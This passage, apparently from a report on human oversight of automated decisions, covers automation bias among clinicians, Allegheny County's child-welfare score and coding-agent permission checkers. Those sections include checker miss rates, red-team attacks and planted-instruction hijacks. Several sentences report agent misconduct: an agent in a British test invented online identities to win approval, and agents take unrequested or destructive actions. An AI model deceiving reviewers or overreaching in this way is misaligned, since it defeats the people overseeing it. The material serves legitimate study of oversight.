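Radiologists have training and can examine the image themselves, but wrong AI advice still misleads many of them. The study of 27 radiologists mentioned earlier first gave them ten mammograms with correct suggestions, to build trust in the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

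| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers supplied the suggestions themselves and presented them as the output of a new AI product. The suggestions were also wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which is a high error rate. The results show how strongly a trusted recommendation can influence a radiologist, but a hospital cannot use them to predict how many errors to expect from a real tool.

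Experience offered more protection in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 scans with and without AI, and the AI findings on some scans were false. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the false findings. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times.

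*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar difference among trainees in breast imaging. Misleading estimates from a language model nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage trainees on cancer cases, but didn't reduce the accuracy of trainees who had completed a dedicated period in breast imaging. A hospital that assigns its most junior staff to check AI output is therefore probably choosing the people least able to do it.

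Doctors can also gain little from an AI system that diagnoses better than they do. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only the usual resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Current models are considerably stronger, so the physicians' scores are better evidence of how people use advice than of what AI can now do.

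More recent research has moved closer to ordinary practice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an assistant that made suggestions aloud while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient, and found a sign of overreliance. It cites other work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from language models after training in using AI, or when the AI is part of a collaborative workflow.

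*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients. The researchers tried to distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. They did little better than chance, and concluded that the physicians were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments. That is reassuring, but the notes would look the same if the physicians had ignored the chatbot. The comparison also does not show whether the physicians would have noticed if the chatbot had made a serious mistake.

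### When reviewers caught a faulty score

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that used government records to rate each case from 1 to 20. A technical fault then caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, often by treating them as zero, and the workers had to notice the resulting mistakes in real cases.

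*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores hotline workers saw with those the tool should have shown. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. The hotline workers had evidently noticed real signs of danger that the displayed scores did not reflect.

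Workers found it harder to override scores that were too high. The tool flagged the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject a flagged case. They sent 66% of all flagged cases for investigation. They followed mistaken flags less often, but still sent 57% of those cases for investigation. Some of those decisions may have been right, because the correct score was itself an estimate.

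De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers had heard the call, which the tool had not used, and they had the access and time to look up the correct records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study was not an experiment, so it cannot show which of these reasons mattered most. Most scoring errors were also small. Still, the workers and the Wisconsin judge both had experience and may have had information that the algorithm lacked. A reviewer who has only the information the AI system used is much less likely to improve on its output.

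### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Many laws rely on a human reviewer to make an algorithm safe. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, others stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require.

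An organization can easily satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve each one. Letting people override the algorithm helps only if they do so in the right cases, and in most of the evidence Green reviews, they do not. Policies that require meaningful review call for the reviewer to understand the algorithm and weigh all the evidence, but Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check the system.

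Green's second argument is that ineffective review can be worse than none, because it makes a bad algorithm look acceptable. In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion. The court upheld one sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. If the score isn't allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is, the court should have asked whether it was accurate and fair enough.

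Reviewers can also take the blame for choices made by people with more power. Police in Detroit arrested an innocent black man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the officers for a poor investigation. Green agrees that the officers could have been more thorough, but the chief and the companies had chosen to use a system that, by the chief's own account, was wrong 96% of the time.

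Before a public agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and to show evidence that the planned human review works. The public would then review the proposal, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

One reply to Green is that he reads the evidence too pessimistically. In the child-welfare study, reviewers corrected an algorithm under real conditions. Green mentions that research but contrasts it with studies in which wrong algorithmic advice made experts' decisions worse. In the later Wisconsin trial, replacing a judge with the algorithm would have increased errors. Much of the evidence that overrides are harmful also comes from studies of people without relevant training, or from measures of average accuracy, which ignore how serious each error is.

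These replies weaken Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but they do not answer his argument about responsibility. Even an excellent reviewer cannot make a use of AI fair if its purpose is unjust. The mixed results also support Green's demand for evidence, because review that works at a child-welfare hotline may fail in a radiology department. But until an agency has used a system for some time, it can hardly prove that reviewers will catch a rare kind of error.

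Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, raises similar concerns about the human review requirements that US states are now adopting for AI in government. In his own research, people relied more over time on AI systems that gave direct answers, and they missed even obvious errors when the systems later gave wrong guidance. The article gives no figures, but it offers public agencies a useful test, which is whether staff still detect failures after using a system for a long time.

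### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may look mainly for reasons to agree with it. Reviewers can instead record their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer, then decide whether to revise that judgement.

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested this later in 2019. In an experiment with 1,156 people on bail and 732 on loans, each participant made 40 predictions. The researchers used the same scoring formula as before:

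| Method | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Person sees the algorithm's estimate from the start | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Person predicts first, then sees the estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

In both settings, people did best when they made their own prediction before seeing the estimate, though only slightly better than when they saw the estimate from the start. Even before seeing the estimate for a case, those who predicted first did better than people who never saw any estimates, apparently because they had learned from earlier ones.

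The effect on racial bias was larger. When the algorithm's estimate was higher than people's own, the gap between how much it influenced predictions about black and white defendants fell by about 80%. But predicting first did not help people recognise when the algorithm was wrong, and the algorithm alone still did better. Asking people to predict first is therefore a modest improvement, but it cannot replace relevant knowledge.

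*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) compared several cognitive forcing designs, which make people think before they accept AI advice. In an online experiment with 199 participants, some people had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing the advice with an explanation did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

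Professionals may dislike the procedure too. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not make them slower. Recording an answer first can therefore protect people from bad advice but also make them too attached to their own answer.

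The time added by making a first judgement probably depends on how much work the AI's answer would otherwise save. In the 2024 trial of physicians, those with the language model spent an average of 519 seconds on each case, compared with 565 for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. A first judgement would have added little time for these physicians, because they were already doing most of the work. It would add far more in a job where reviewers normally just glance at the AI's answer, though those reviewers may also be the ones who most need to make a first judgement.

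Showing reviewers arguments for more than one answer is another way to make them deliberate. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and let them discuss each one with a version of GPT-4, a model from 2023 that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. This helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. The procedure may still be worthwhile for a high-stakes decision if missing an error does much more harm than overriding a correct answer.

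In the Utah acne pilot, a physician could score the photographs before seeing the app's score. That would test the app's assessment of the patient as well as its choice of cream. A finance reviewer could look up the supplier's bank details in the signed contract before opening the agent's payment request. When there is no obvious answer to record first, as with a long plan written by an agent, the reviewer can instead write down what an acceptable plan must include and what would justify rejecting it.

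### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer helps most when their mistakes differ from the first reviewer's. Suppose two people each catch 70% of dangerous errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so together they catch 91%. But if the same misleading AI recommendation influences both, the second person might catch only a fifth of what the first one missed. Together they would then catch 76%, and the review would still take twice as much of people's time as using one reviewer.

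When two people review a decision, the second should decide without seeing the first person's answer or, if possible, the AI's. Someone also has to settle disagreements. If either reviewer can stop an action, the pair will catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. Two people who each wrongly stop 4% of harmless actions could together stop nearly 8%. That may be acceptable for a supplier payment, which the company can send the next day, but less so for urgent medical treatment.

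In breast screening, two radiologists often read the same mammogram. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes three ways of adding AI. The AI can replace one radiologist as an independent reader, sort the scans by how likely they are to show cancer, as in a large Swedish trial, or advise a radiologist during the reading. An independent AI reader suits second review best, because the radiologist can reach a conclusion before seeing the AI's. If the AI sorts the scans, a radiologist who knows that a group contains more cancers may become more inclined to report one.

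### Reasons, time and the authority to refuse

In Allegheny County, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory flag but not to follow it. Such a rule makes it easier to agree with the AI system than to disagree, even when the evidence for either choice is equally strong. Requiring written reasons only for overrides has the same effect. Green lists both practices among those that researchers still need to evaluate.

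A fairer rule would require a reason whichever way the reviewer decides, at least for the most serious decisions. The reason should name the evidence the reviewer checked. "The account number matches the signed contract" gives a later auditor much more information than "payment looks correct". Earlier research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues gives this approach some support, since people showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their decisions. Written reasons can still become a formality if reviewers copy the same sentence each time.

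Reviewers also need time that managers will not take away when the queue grows. Spatola points out that productivity targets reward officials for accepting the AI's output, because questioning it slows them down. The EU's data protection supervisor recommends a maximum workload per shift, which would address part of this problem.

More time does not help if people spend it badly. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people read a language model's long answers and then researched the questions online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Reviewers should therefore spend part of their time looking for evidence that the recommendation is wrong, preferably in a source the AI system did not use.

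Finally, a reviewer needs the authority to refuse. Hotline workers in Allegheny County used this authority to reject about a third of the mandatory flags. But people can also use their authority to defeat a system's purpose. Green and Chen report that Kentucky required risk scores in bail decisions from 2011. The scores recommended release without payment for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back.

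Some regulators treat frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really reviewing its recommendations. Green objects that overrides are not valuable in themselves. If an AI system is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer will override only 2% of its recommendations, so a manager who demands more overrides will get more mistakes. It is better to check which recommendations people rejected and whether they were right to do so.

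Reviewers should also have a way to report a suspected fault in the system itself. Allegheny County's workers corrected many individual cases, but the tool kept producing wrong scores until someone discovered the cause. If workers record why they reject a score, a supervisor can look for repeated complaints about the same missing information and have an engineer check the tool.

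## Reviewing fast, routine actions

A finance reviewer can spend half an hour on one large payment, but a developer whose coding agent works all afternoon may see a new request every few seconds. Nearly all of these requests are harmless, and the developer cannot write down an independent judgement of each one. When requests come this often, requiring a person to approve every action takes a lot of time and stops few of the dangerous ones. AI companies have therefore started to use automated checkers for individual decisions. People can still approve the overall plan, interrupt the work, or inspect a sample of it later.

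### Why approving every action fails

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, took inside the company. With manual approval, 720 of them would have interrupted the user. If each interruption took 10 seconds, the user would spend two hours answering requests, and the agent would wait whenever the user was away. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* similarly notes that a developer who has to approve every command cannot start a large task and walk away.

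Users also pay less attention as requests pile up, which developers call approval fatigue. Requests are also hard to review carefully because they usually show a command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request gave too little information for an informed decision. Some cases involved both.

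Requiring more approvals can reduce an organisation's oversight, because people who tire of the requests often switch them off. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts turned off.

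Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes often still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code and 67% among the others, which was not a significant difference. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own habits.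 Still, a company should probably not expect a warning or a training course to solve the problem.

### Anthropic's experiment with a planted command

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test so far of how well people review an agent's actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

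Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Claude Code's automated checker, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The checker's block rate did not change with session length.

The checker blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the checker missed, so adding a person to every decision would have achieved almost nothing in this experiment. If both had reviewed every command, they would together have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

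Developers would probably do better in their own work, because the testers used an environment built for the study, with no code or data of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing there could do any damage. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment measures how often people miss a single blatant danger among many harmless requests, not how often they catch subtler mistakes. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between people, if those who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked through fastest.

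Anthropic was also testing its own product, shortly before making it the default. The company reports no false-alarm rate for this experiment, in which a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, even if developers working on their own projects stopped such commands four times as often as these testers did, they would stop 54% of them, far fewer than the checker did.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each one and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Anthropic then counted sessions with a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting production data. These made up 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automated checker. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because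 users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, so anyone who followed that advice would have moved some of the riskiest work into the manual group.

### What a high approval rate means

Anthropic treats the 97% approval rate for permission prompts as a sign that many users click without reading. Its earlier figure, from March 2026, was 93%. Either figure fits careless users, but also careful users of an agent that rarely asks for anything dangerous. Let e be the share of requests that a user ought to refuse, c the user's catch rate, and f the share of harmless requests that the user refuses. Then

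approval rate = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − c)

A reviewer's approval rate alone doesn't show how well they catch dangerous requests. If 3% of requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. If only 0.5% are dangerous, a reviewer who catches a tenth of them and refuses 3% of the harmless ones also approves about 97%. OpenAI's automated checker approves about 99% of the requests it reviews, according to Trębacz and colleagues, yet it caught over 90% of the dangerous actions in their main tests.

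Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that people object when they have something substantial to judge. It doesn't prove that they ignore permission requests, because a plan contains many choices that a user might want to change. Users reject a plan by choosing an option to keep planning, so some rejections are probably requests for a revision.

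People can also tell necessary permission requests from excessive ones when there are few of them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide whether to approve each action allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones and blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. Of these participants, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. They spent about 8 seconds on each action.

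In a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions by itself and sent the other ten to the participant. These ten included all seven excessive actions, but participants blocked only 53.9% of those seven. Even when a checker escalates the right actions, then, human reviewers can still approve nearly half of the excessive ones.

A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. That setting looks cautious but only postpones the decision, so most decisions came back to them during the task. This group blocked only 39.6% of the excessive actions. Yan could not determine why they approved more, and the study involved no real money or data.

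Frequent approval is not evidence of trust either. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they gave up reading the details because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. If a tool learns from past approvals and starts to allow similar actions automatically, it could therefore be relying on approvals that users gave out of exhaustion rather than preference.

### How an automated checker sorts actions

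Claude Code's checker shows how software can replace most of the approvals. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the product's current documentation, and the company's engineering account from March 2026 describe these steps:

1. Claude Code applies any rules that the user or their company has written, which can allow an action, refuse it or send it to a person. It sets aside rules so broad that they would let the agent run any program.
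2. It allows the agent to read files and to edit files inside the project folder, with exceptions for some protected files. Developers can usually inspect and undo such edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code.
3. A separate AI model reviews nearly everything else, such as shell commands and web requests. It starts with a quick yes-or-no answer, and Anthropic tuned this filter to block when in doubt.
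4. If the quick filter flags an action, the model examines it again and reasons step by step before deciding.
5. If the model blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The two rounds of review are meant to save time and reduce false alarms. In Anthropic's March tests, the quick filter alone flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the slower second review cut that to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

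The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the checker into a bad decision. Human reviewers usually lack this protection, as in the British safety test in which an agent invented online identities to win approval. The checker also does not see the web pages and files the agent has read, since these may contain planted instructions. A separate filter scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

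Some blocked actions are harmless, so it matters that the agent can try another route. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the checker misses 17% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. In 100,000 actions, it would stop 83 dangerous ones, miss 17, and block about 400 harmless ones. If a person had to review every block, about five out of six would be false alarms, and that person could soon tire of them as well.

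OpenAI's checker, by contrast, reviews only Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach. Most commands run inside the sandbox. In the example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside and the checker reviewed the other 720. It refused 7, and the agent found a safer alternative for 4 of these, so the user had to answer 3 requests instead of 720.

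### How often automated checkers are wrong

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an early independent test of Claude Code's checker on tasks that deliberately left the scope or the risk unclear. The table compares its results with those that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their own checkers. The miss rate is the share of dangerous or unauthorised actions that the checker allowed, or 100% minus the catch rate.

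| Date (2026) | Checker | What the test used | Miss rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Code | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | – | 0.4% |
| March | Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% | – |
| March | Claude Code | 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data | 5.7% | – |
| April | Claude Code (independent test) | 160 actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 70.3% | 31.9% |
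| April | Codex | Artificial cases of an overeager agent | 9.7% | – |
| April | Codex | Artificial cases of planted instructions | 0.7% | – |
| April | Codex | A hard set from a monitoring benchmark | 3.9% | – |
| August | Claude Code | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | – |

The independent test covered 253 actions, some of which did not go to the checker. When Ji and colleagues included those, the miss rate was 81.0%. They do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because their tasks were much more ambiguous than ordinary work. The 17% is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, which gives a standard confidence interval of about 9% to 30%.

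The miss rate of Claude Code's checker rises from 11% for blatant dangers to 17% for real cases of overreach and 70% for ambiguous requests. The versions and test sets differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the pattern makes sense because software can recognise a destructive command fairly well, while often only the user knows what they meant by "clean up". In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

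A later independent comparison, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), was also less favourable than Anthropic's own tests. It measured how often a coding task ended in harm. On one set of 682 tasks, the rate was 19.7% without approval and 14.8% with Claude Code's checker. On a harder set, it was 71.6% without approval and 62.7% with the checker, which also blocked 3.9% of matching harmless tasks. The checker ran on an OpenAI model instead of one of Anthropic's, so the results may understate how well the product normally works.

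Wu, Chen and colleagues also built their own checker, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and then judges what the command did there. When they put it inside Claude Code with the same models, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the harder one. The checker covers only shell commands and needs a copy from which nothing can escape. But its results suggest that automated checkers, like human reviewers, may benefit more from better evidence than from stricter instructions.

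Checkers can improve after outside testing. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking Claude Code's checker with artificial cases, and Anthropic then strengthened it. Across all of Apollo's attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against applying these rates to ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted.

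Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack agents through planted instructions, and none succeeded against the three Claude models it tested with the checker on. Most of this protection came from the models rather than the checker, since attacks on Anthropic's latest models had an average success rate of only 0.09% with the checker off. Simon Willison, a software developer who has long warned about such attacks, wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation.

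### Sandboxes and plan approval

A sandbox prevents some kinds of harm without anyone having to judge individual actions. An agent without network access cannot send out a password, whatever instructions it follows. But sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that people have to configure each new capability, and that any task that needs the network or the host computer weakens the isolation. The agent can also do damage inside the sandbox, such as by ruining the project it is working on. OpenAI's checker would not detect this damage because, according to *Auto-review*, it evaluates only the agent's requests to cross the sandbox boundary.

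Approving a plan lets the user make one substantial decision before the agent makes many small ones. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can read files and run commands to explore the project, but in normal use it cannot edit the source code until the user approves a written plan. The user can rewrite the plan or ask for changes first. After approving it, the user can either let the automated checker review the agent's work or approve each edit by hand.

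Reviewing an agent's plan works well for catching the mistakes that developers notice most. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of respondents had interrupted an agent because it misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% had interrupted one because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A wrong direction is often visible in a plan, and the user is well placed to recognise it, but a dangerous command may not appear there. The agent therefore still needs a checker or a sandbox while it works.

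An agent can also depart from an approved plan. About half of the developers surveyed had intervened because an agent changed more than they requested, and 59% of that group wanted it to check in when it left the original plan. This is sensible because an approval should cover only what the user had the chance to read. Anthropic applies a similar rule to its checker. To clear a block on overwriting shared history, the user must name the specific code branch rather than just give the agent general permission.

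### Watching and interrupting

Many experienced users stop approving individual actions and watch the agent instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people used Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026, before the automated checker existed. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But users also interrupted the agent more as they gained experience, from 5% of turns after about 10 sessions to around 9% later. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

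Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent, not a loss of oversight, since users who approve each step have little reason to interrupt. That interpretation is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many dangerous actions people stopped. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also have interrupted more because they attempted harder tasks. Software is unusually easy to supervise this way because a developer can run the code and see whether it works.

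People can realistically watch an agent during short pieces of work. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. By January 2026, however, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, while Mackworth's subjects could keep watching for rare events for only half an hour. A user who leaves an agent running overnight is not monitoring it. In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, but many also found supervision tiring.

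The agent can share some of the burden by stopping when it is unsure. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. Some of those questions may have been unnecessary. However, according to the current documentation, auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without asking. This makes long tasks smoother but removes some chances for users to correct misunderstandings, the kind of error the checker handles worst.

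### Checking a sample afterwards

For reversible actions, a person can check some of the work once it is finished. Claude Code has a mode for this, in which the agent edits files freely and the developer later reads a list of the changes. For a large stream, the reviewer can take a random sample. If a share p of all actions is wrong and the reviewer checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one error is roughly

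1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

provided that the reviewer recognises every error they see. If they recognise only a share c, then p × c replaces p.

The agent at the invented company from earlier makes 1,900 internal edits a day, and a reviewer checks 5% of them, or 95. If 1% of the edits are wrong, the reviewer has about a 62% chance of finding an error each day. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance is 9% a day, but it rises to about 85% over 20 working days. So the reviewer will probably find a common fault within days and a rare one within weeks.

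Reviewing the sample directly corrects few errors. At an error rate of 1%, the agent makes 19 wrong edits a day, and the reviewer will see one of them on average. The benefit comes from following up on the errors the reviewer finds, such as by searching the other edits for the same mistake and fixing its cause. Even if the reviewer finds no errors in 95 edits, the true error rate could still be about 3%, by the statistical rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the sample size.

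A random sample will usually miss a single disastrous action among thousands, so the company should also review every action that looks unusual, such as an edit to a file the agent has never touched. Some of the reviewed actions should still be chosen at random, because nobody can list every kind of mistake in advance. The company should sample both what the automated checker allowed and what it blocked, to find its misses and false alarms.

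Sampling requires records, which many developers do not keep. In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, only 20% of respondents said they logged or audited their agents' actions, even though the tools make it possible. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes logs of users' requests, approval decisions and the results of the agent's actions. The final code is a poor substitute for these logs because it does not show that an agent read a secret file along the way.

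Undoing actions afterwards had mixed results in a test by Wu, Chen and colleagues. They used a system that shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets it reverse them. On the harder set of tasks, where the harm was deleted or overwritten files, this cut the harm rate from 71.6% to 35.3%. On the other set, which included leaked credentials, the rate was 21.2%, no better than the 19.7% without any approval. The agent was checking its own work, and a person might have undone more of the damage, though neither could take back a leaked password.

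### Changes that still need a person

Few actions in a typical stream are irreversible. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built and found that 0.8% of them, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour would take 8 irreversible ones, which a person could review properly. The figure is approximate because a Claude model classified the actions from limited context and could not tell real ones from tests. Some customers' agents will also take far more irreversible actions than the average.

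Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though its checker did much better than the testers. This advice is consistent with the evidence, because the testers performed badly on one command in a long series of requests, in an environment where they had nothing to lose. An engineer has a much better chance of noticing a mistake when they receive a single request to change a live database, know what the database is for, and have time to look. Developers seem to want this division of work, since 65% of those surveyed would like the agent to check in before it changes critical, production or security-sensitive code.

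By default, Claude Code's checker blocks production releases and database migrations, but users can override many of its blocks by what they say in the conversation, and the checker is sometimes wrong about what they agreed to. A company that wants a person to decide should therefore write a rule that always sends those commands to a person for approval. Telling the agent to wait for review is less reliable, because the checker looks for that instruction in the conversation, and the instruction can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation.

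## Limiting actions that are too fast to review

An engineer can review an AI agent's request to change a live database because the agent can wait for an answer. But a trading program can place thousands of orders while its operator reads one warning, and a self-driving car can reach an obstacle before a distracted driver looks up. When harm comes faster than a person can understand the situation, people have to act beforehand, either by setting limits that software enforces or by deciding that the system should not take the action at all.

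### How long people take to respond

To stop something dangerous, a person has to notice it, understand it, decide what to do and act. They can prevent the harm only if

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting < T

where T is again the time until the harm is permanent. A loud alarm shortens the noticing but may do little for the understanding.

The best measurements of how quickly people respond come from studies of cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle and then ask the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, almost all in driving simulators. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover, and when the warning used sound or vibration. They took longer when they were holding a device or looking at something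 other than the road.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, found that drivers needed 2.72 seconds on average to take over control from an automated driving system. A car at 120 km/h travels about 90 metres in that time. The averages for different groups of drivers ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, though the slowest group had a 60-second countdown and so had little reason to hurry.

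Drivers vary a lot in how long they need to take over from an automated car. Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* describes a simulator study in which 26 people took over at 70 mph without any emergency. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels half a mile in the longest of those times. A designer who plans for the average driver will therefore leave many drivers too little time.

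Takeover time ends when the driver first deliberately steers or brakes, which is before they have avoided anything. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car's warning should allow for

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

In the studies where both could be calculated, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6 seconds. Drivers therefore need more time after their first reaction than before it. Researchers have recommended allowing drivers a total of 5 to 15 seconds, depending on the situation.

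When drivers get less warning, they react faster but often drive worse. In one experiment, drivers took over in an average of 2.1 seconds when given 5 seconds' warning and 2.9 seconds when given 7. In another, a simulated car handed over control shortly before roadworks blocked its lane. Three of the nine drivers with 2 seconds' warning failed to stay in the marked lane, while everyone with 5 or 8 seconds stayed in it. The drivers in this second experiment had no other task and were mostly watching the road.

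Drivers may take a very early warning for a false alarm and ignore it. Some people do not step in at all. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times, mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car crash straight into an object.

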